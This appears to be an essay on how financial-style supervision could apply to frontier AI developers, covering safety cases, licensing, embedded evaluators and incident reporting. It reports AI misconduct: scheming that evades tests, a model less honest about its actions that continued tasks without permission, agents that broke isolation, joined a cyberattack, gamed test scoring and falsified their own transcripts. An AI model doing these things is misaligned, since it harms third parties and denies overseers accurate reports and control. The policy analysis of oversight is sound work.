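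A deeper difference is that an AI model may behave differently during a test, while a savings account pays 1% whether or not the FCA is looking at it. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) uses "scheming" to mean AI systems hiding their capabilities and objectives and covertly pursuing goals that people did not intend. A supervisor could not rule this out by running more tests of the same kind, because a scheming model that recognised the tests could pass all of them.

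Supervisors could follow up on real tasks as well as relying on tests. In July, OpenAI described building new tests from failures it had seen in real use, and reported that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely once deployed.

Existing tests have also been good enough to stop a release. OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it would continue a task without asking permission. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems on both faults, which closely resemble those an alignment duty would be meant to prevent.

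A developer can find that a new model is worse than the last one without learning whether the last one was good enough. OpenAI's results are also hard to compare with those of a company that runs different tests. A supervisor could make results comparable by running the same unpublished tests on every developer's models. It would then have something like the FCA's market-wide insurance data, though only for the faults it had thought to test for.

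### The July intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and were looking for a way to cheat.

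A broad duty would have been easy to apply to this case. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, so a supervisor would hardly need a technical standard to decide that the agents had departed from their developer's intentions. A standard that applied only to products on sale would also not have covered the attack, because it took place during testing.

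The evidence was less reliable than bank records usually are. Agents looked for ways to alter the transcripts of their own work, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A salesperson who mis-sold payment protection insurance could leave things out of a customer's file, but could not normally rewrite the recording of a telephone call. A supervisor of AI developers would therefore need them to keep logs that their agents cannot access. Engineers can specify and test this requirement, so it would suit an early technical standard.

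METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. But OpenAI also extended the visit from two days to six and supplied fuller data when METR pointed out gaps. METR says that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

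Many banks would volunteer less than OpenAI did about the intrusion, but the FCA can require documents, choose the period it examines and order a skilled person's report. The Decoder reported that, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. If the law made reporting compulsory, a supervisor could use the reports much as the FCA uses complaints, to identify developers with recurring problems.

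### Harm that money cannot repair

PPI compensation returned money to people who had lost it, but compensation may not be able to remedy the worst harms from AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An ombudsman cannot compensate people who have died, and a developer might be unable to pay for economic damage on that scale.

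The limit on what a developer can pay also weakens its incentive to take care. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing £500 billion of damage, and the developer is worth £100 billion. The expected damage is £500 million, but the developer's expected loss is only £100 million, because it can't lose more than it has. On average, it would save money by skipping a £200 million precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would cost less than half the expected damage it prevented.

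Compensation could still deal with ordinary failures such as lost backups, which will probably be much more common. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined possible American legislation on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies that complied with the new safety rules would still be liable for harm under existing law. The High Court similarly rejected the banks' argument in the PPI case that following the detailed rules was enough.

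To prevent irreversible harm, a supervisor would have to act before a developer released a model, and sometimes before training continued. Financial regulation already does some of this. The Consumer Duty prohibits a firm from launching a product that fails its tests, and GAP insurers paused sales without any finding that they had broken the rules.

A supervisor could base its decision on a safety case, the structured argument that Schuett and colleagues recommend. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to decisions about both developing and deploying a system. OpenAI now accepts much of this. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By November, the company had introduced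 safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a possible review by an internal advisory group, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but no outsider has to agree to the company's decision.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and admits that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. One difficulty is that a safety case covers deployment in a given context, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains. An aircraft manufacturer can describe the conditions in which its aircraft will fly, but the developer of a general-purpose agent can't describe every context in advance, because the agent might book flights for one customer and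 manage another's servers. The developer could instead make a separate case for each kind of access. For example, it could withhold the power to delete files until it had a convincing argument for granting it.

Reviewing these arguments takes time. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones, while Anthropic plans to try waiting only 14 days with its own models. The FCA took five months from requesting GAP insurers' figures to announcing the pause in sales, even though it understood the product well. An AI supervisor would probably need inspectors who already knew the developer and had followed the model's training.

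### Who could stop a developer

A firm needs the FCA's permission to carry on regulated financial business in the UK, and the FCA can restrict or withdraw that permission. This helps explain why GAP insurers agreed to a voluntary pause.

Neither Britain nor the United States licenses frontier developers in this way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, but it relies largely on developers' cooperation and cannot fine them or block a release. The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. It can tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that does not comply. But these powers concern the European market, and they would not obviously reach a model that a company was still training in California.

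The American government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that commits them to four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They agree to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards.

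California went a little further in September, when its governor signed two laws that create a framework for independent evaluations and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessments and incident reporting.

Amodei's November proposal comes closer to the FCA's powers. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run compulsory tests. The law would also allow a model's training or use to be blocked if its capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. OpenAI's proposal of the same day leaves open who would enforce its limits.

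Congress may not agree to any of this. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Some lawmakers think his proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which could change the prospects for both approaches.

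AI developers could still be licensed, however. A legislature could identify a handful of frontier developers more easily than the FCA can keep track of about 38,000 smaller firms. A licence would also give a supervisor options between a warning and a ban, such as letting a developer train a model but not connect it to the internet. This condition would be realistic, since OpenAI already trains its frontier models without live internet access. But the country where the developer trains its models would have to impose the condition, because Britain could keep a dangerous model off the British market and still suffer from an accident during testing abroad.

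### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

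Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can give orders, while METR, one of the evaluators, can only publish. Anthropic also chose the evaluators itself, and some of the others need its approval before they publish anything. METR is in a better position than an accountant paid by the client, because it takes no money from AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that by mid-October OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan for embedded evaluators.

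Another weakness is the small number of evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's industry sells security services, but he is probably right about the workload, since METR's investigators struggled with the records of a single incident.

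A regulator could hire more people at a modest cost. Assigning 40 inspectors to each of five developers, at £250,000 a year per inspector including overheads, would cost £50 million a year. The developers could pay this through a levy, as financial firms do for the FCA. It would be harder to find 200 people who understand frontier models and do not already work for a developer. Some would leave for higher pay once they had learned the job.

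Government bodies could supply part of this expertise. The UK AI Security Institute already knows how to test frontier models, and Parliament could give it enforcement powers or have it advise a regulator that has them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening CAISI, a federal AI testing and standards body, as the US government's main institution for frontier AI safety. Developers might be less willing to share models voluntarily with a testing body that can punish them, so the body would also need a legal right of access.

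### New practices or new paperwork

Under Treating Customers Fairly, most firms collected evidence to support what they already did. Developers have started to produce documents that could serve the same purpose. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its safety practices align with new legal requirements in California and the EU. This is proper, and a regulator would need such a description, but a company that starts with its current practices and matches them to the law is unlikely to discover that it should be doing something else. The system cards that developers publish about their models have a similar weakness when the developer chooses the tests.

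A company could probably satisfy much of the White House accord with an internal team, an auditor and a board committee, without changing how it trains its models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Its members will know the subject well, but they may be tempted to adopt their current practices as the standard. The FSA's system for confirming industry guidance could partly solve this, because a regulator could refuse to recognise a weak standard.

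Even so, developers seem to have changed more in the second half of 2026 than most financial firms did in the first years of TCF. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and restructured its research systems to contain its models better. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and plans to move more than 100 others. These measures cost far more than the posters and spreadsheets that financial firms produced in response to TCF.

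This evidence comes mostly from the companies, and OpenAI made many of its changes only after a public failure. Anthropic says no security incident caused its delay. It also released two new frontier models in November, so the delay has not stopped it from competing. A supervisor could look for real change by asking each developer which decisions its safety evidence had altered. If a developer had never delayed a release, removed a feature or changed a training target because of its own findings, the supervisor would have good reason to examine how the developer produced those findings.

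### Black's trust paradox

Black calls trust the ultimate paradox of principles-based regulation. Regulators and firms can develop trust by working out together what a principle means, but they need some trust before they can begin. She thinks the full form of this regulation requires close engagement between the two sides, firms that want to do more than the minimum, clear communication of the regulator's goals, and predictable enforcement. The United States would also need to restrain its culture of litigation.

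British finance never fully met these conditions. Many firms did as little as they could under TCF, and the banks took the FSA to court over PPI. But firms and the FSA had dealt with each other for years, and firms knew that the regulator could restrict their business if they misled it.

AI developers have a shorter history with governments than financial firms do, and some of it gives little reason for trust. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. In October it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

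The threat of lawsuits makes it riskier for developers to be open with supervisors, because a plaintiff may later use a developer's frank account of a near-miss against it in an American court. Amodei's proposal to keep companies liable would protect victims, but it would also give developers a reason to stay silent. A legislature could reduce this conflict between protecting victims and encouraging openness by keeping incident reports out of civil cases, while leaving victims free to prove their claims with other evidence.

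The good relationships with companies that gave METR access also affected how it wrote its report on the Hugging Face attack. In a footnote, METR explains that it relies on these relationships and knew its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine future incidents. This concern influenced its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and its unusual openness about the influence makes them easier to believe.

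Inspectors with a legal right of entry would not depend on developers to invite them back. They would still need employees to tell them which of the many logs to read and which concerns were never logged. A supervisor could encourage this openness by treating early, honest reports leniently and punishing concealment severely. But the first developer to report a serious failure would have to do so before anyone knew whether the supervisor would keep its promise of leniency.
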